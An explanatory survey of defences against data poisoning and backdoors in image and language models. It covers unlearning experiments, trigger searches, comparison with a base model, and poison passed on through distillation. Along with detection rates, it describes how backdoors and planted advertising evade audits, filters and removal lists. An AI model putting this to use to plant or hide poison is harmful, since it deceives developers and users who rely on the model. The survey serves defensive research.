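Retraining a large model is expensive, so even a developer with a complete list of the poisoned samples may prefer to adjust the existing model. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods for making such adjustments. They gave each method every poisoned sample and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. They tested the methods on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and on GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned on film reviews.

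No method removed every kind of poison. The table shows results for an attack that lowers the image classifier's overall accuracy.

| Accuracy on clean test images | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 81.7% | 77.2% | 69.6% |
| Further training on the clean data | 87.7% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains a copy to differ from the old model on the poison | 85.5% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
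| Further training of the last layers only | 71.2% | 72.7% | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 49.9% | 50.7% | 43.3% |
| Reversing the training steps on the poison | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Full retraining without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Three of these methods left the classifier worse than the poison had. An accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing among ten classes. The simplest method, further training on clean data, repaired most of the damage, but it usually failed against attacks aimed at particular inputs, even when overall accuracy was good. Reversing the training steps weakened the targeted attack on the image classifier but had no similar effect on GPT-2.

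Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effects of poisoned data are hard to remove from a trained model. Poisoned samples move the model further than clean samples do, so undoing the change takes more computation. They also move it in directions that clean samples barely affect, so further training on clean data doesn't reverse the change. Experiments with simple linear models supported both explanations.

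A common check can also make failed unlearning look successful. It tests whether the model's error on a deleted sample is still unusually low, which would suggest that the model had trained on it. Most of the methods did well on this check. A more sensitive check used known random noise that had been added to some training images. If a model has forgotten those images, the noise should not correlate with how the model's error changes when the images are altered. After unlearning, the two were still correlated.

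### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Later work hasn't produced a dependable replacement for retraining. *MUBox* (2025) again gave unlearning methods the complete list of poisoned samples and found that the methods' effectiveness varied greatly with the type of attack and its settings.

Developers who have only damaged copies of the samples might still be able to use them for unlearning. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) found that masking up to about 30% of the text to be forgotten barely affected unlearning in language models. Missing whole samples is a different problem, though, and a backdoor could depend on the masked words.

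Another approach is to complete the list of poisoned samples before retraining. *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* starts from an input on which the model misbehaves. The auditor alters that input in several ways and looks for training samples whose estimated influence on the output drops sharply. Deleting those samples and retraining the model removed the effects of three kinds of image poisoning. Like other influence methods, this one needs a known example of the misbehaviour, and it still requires retraining.

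For now, a developer with a reliable list has good reason to retrain if the model matters enough. Unlearning may be worth trying on a model that would otherwise stay in use unchanged, as long as the developer then tests for the specific attack.

### Searching a model for triggers

Someone who downloads a model usually has neither its training data nor a list of poisoned samples, so they can only test the model itself. Standard benchmarks do little to reveal poisoning. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones. In their most vulnerable setting, 11 of 12 fine-tuned models inserted the attacker's content in over 70% of responses to the targeted task, but scores on three general benchmarks changed by an average of one percentage point.

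For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors to test whether an auditor can find the triggers. They assumed that the auditor has the model's parameters and knows what kind of behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

The simplest search worked best. It inserted about 24,000 random tokens, and the real trigger, into roughly 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by how often each produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that constructed candidate triggers mathematically never found it.

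These figures are optimistic for a real audit, because the researchers put the trigger on the list and inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. An auditor would have to guess both the trigger and its position, and a trigger of several words would be unlikely to appear on a list of single tokens. Some backdoors have no fixed wording to find, such as one in the study that made the model negative about a particular person whenever a user mentioned that person.

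False alarms were also common. Half of the harmless candidate strings made one model, which should have refused harmful requests, comply at least 53% of the time. In another model, which sorted requests into safe and unsafe, 97% of random candidates changed the answer. A string that produces bad behaviour may therefore expose a general weakness in the model rather than a planted trigger.

To separate the two, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the input affects the link between the model's parameters and the behaviour, a quantity they call σ₁. They compared its value with and without each candidate c:

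ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

Nearly all the planted triggers had a ratio of 0.80 or less, while most of the misleading strings had a higher one. But the limit given in the method's description is 0.70, so the 0.80 limit needs testing on new models.

Researchers also tried to weaken backdoors by deleting parts of the models, without finding the triggers. Removing half of the attention heads, which combine information from different words, cut the success rate of backdoors against refusals from about 21% to 10%. It also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. Backdoors that changed the tone of answers were harder to remove, and became stronger in some models that had large parts deleted.

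### Comparing a model with the one it came from

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, look for poison that has no trigger and instead affects every request of one kind, such as requests for a short poem. Their October 2026 method compares a fine-tuned model with the base model from which its developer started:

1. Give both models prompts from 141 kinds of task and compare the probabilities they assign to each next word.
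2. Keep the three tasks on which the models differ most.
3. Collect both models' answers to those tasks and search for wording that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the base model's.

The researchers tested it on 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and 108 of Qwen2.5-7B. They called an attack successful if the attacker's content appeared in at least 60% of answers to the targeted task.

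| Result | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted task among the three kept | 73 of 108 | 81 of 108 |
| Poison detected and correct task reported | 56 of 108 | 61 of 108 |
| Successful attacks detected if the auditor already knows the task | 49 of 53 | 46 of 49 |

About half of the attacks were weak, which explains many of the misses. The full method reported the correct task for 45 of the 53 successful Llama attacks. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models because fine-tuning had taught that model to write "make sure" in most of its dialogue summaries.

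The false-positive rate of one in 30 clean models is an imprecise estimate, and it could still mean many false alarms. If one released model in 100 contained a successful attack, and the method detected 85% of those and flagged 3.3% of clean models, only about a fifth of the models it flagged would contain an attack. Searching all 141 tasks instead of three would produce far more false alarms, since that search flagged 21 of the 30 clean models.

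The method depends on the targeted task being on the auditor's list. When Sun and colleagues removed that task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models as clean. An attacker can also evade detection by varying the wording of the planted content. The comparison requires a clean base model, so it may miss poison from the original training, which would be in both models.

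To make the comparison, an auditor needs to know which base model the developer used and have access to it. This is a practical reason to record a model's origin and keep the earlier version available after a newer one replaces it.

### New poisoned data from an affected model

Developers often train a small model (the student) on the answers of a larger one (the teacher), which is called distillation. If the teacher has learned from poisoned data, its answers can form a new poisoned dataset.

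In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) measured this with advertisements for an invented company. They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter teacher model on 10,000 examples, had it answer 5,000 prompts, and trained a 2-billion-parameter student model on the answers. One attack poisoned 25 of the teacher's examples to target a single task, summarising product reviews. The other poisoned 50 examples across many tasks. The table shows how often each model's answers contained the advertisement, averaged over three runs.

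| Attack and test | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 25 examples, targeted task | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| 25 examples, other tasks | 0% | 0% |
| 50 examples, tasks used to train the student | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| 50 examples, tasks new to both models | 5.6% | 33.4% |

The increase on the targeted task could be chance, since results varied by seven to ten points between runs. The increase on new tasks is much clearer. The student had learned to advertise in general, while the teacher advertised mostly on the kinds of task in the poisoned examples.

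The difference makes sense because the student was trained on much more poisoned data. If 69.2% of the teacher's 5,000 answers contained advertisements, the same rate as in testing, about 3,460 were poisoned, compared with 50 of the 10,000 examples used to train the teacher. Chaudhari and colleagues also tried filters for unusual text, bias detectors and language-model judges on the poisoned answers, and none was adequate. Readers can at least see an advertisement, unlike the hidden preference in Phantom Transfer.

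A removal list for the original data doesn't help here. The teacher's answers are new text, so their hashes match nothing on the list, and most are too different from any particular poisoned example for a similarity search to find. The holder of such a dataset needs to know which model wrote it. If that model is affected, the safest course is to discard all its answers, correct or replace the teacher, and generate new answers before retraining the student, because the old ones would teach it the same behaviour again.
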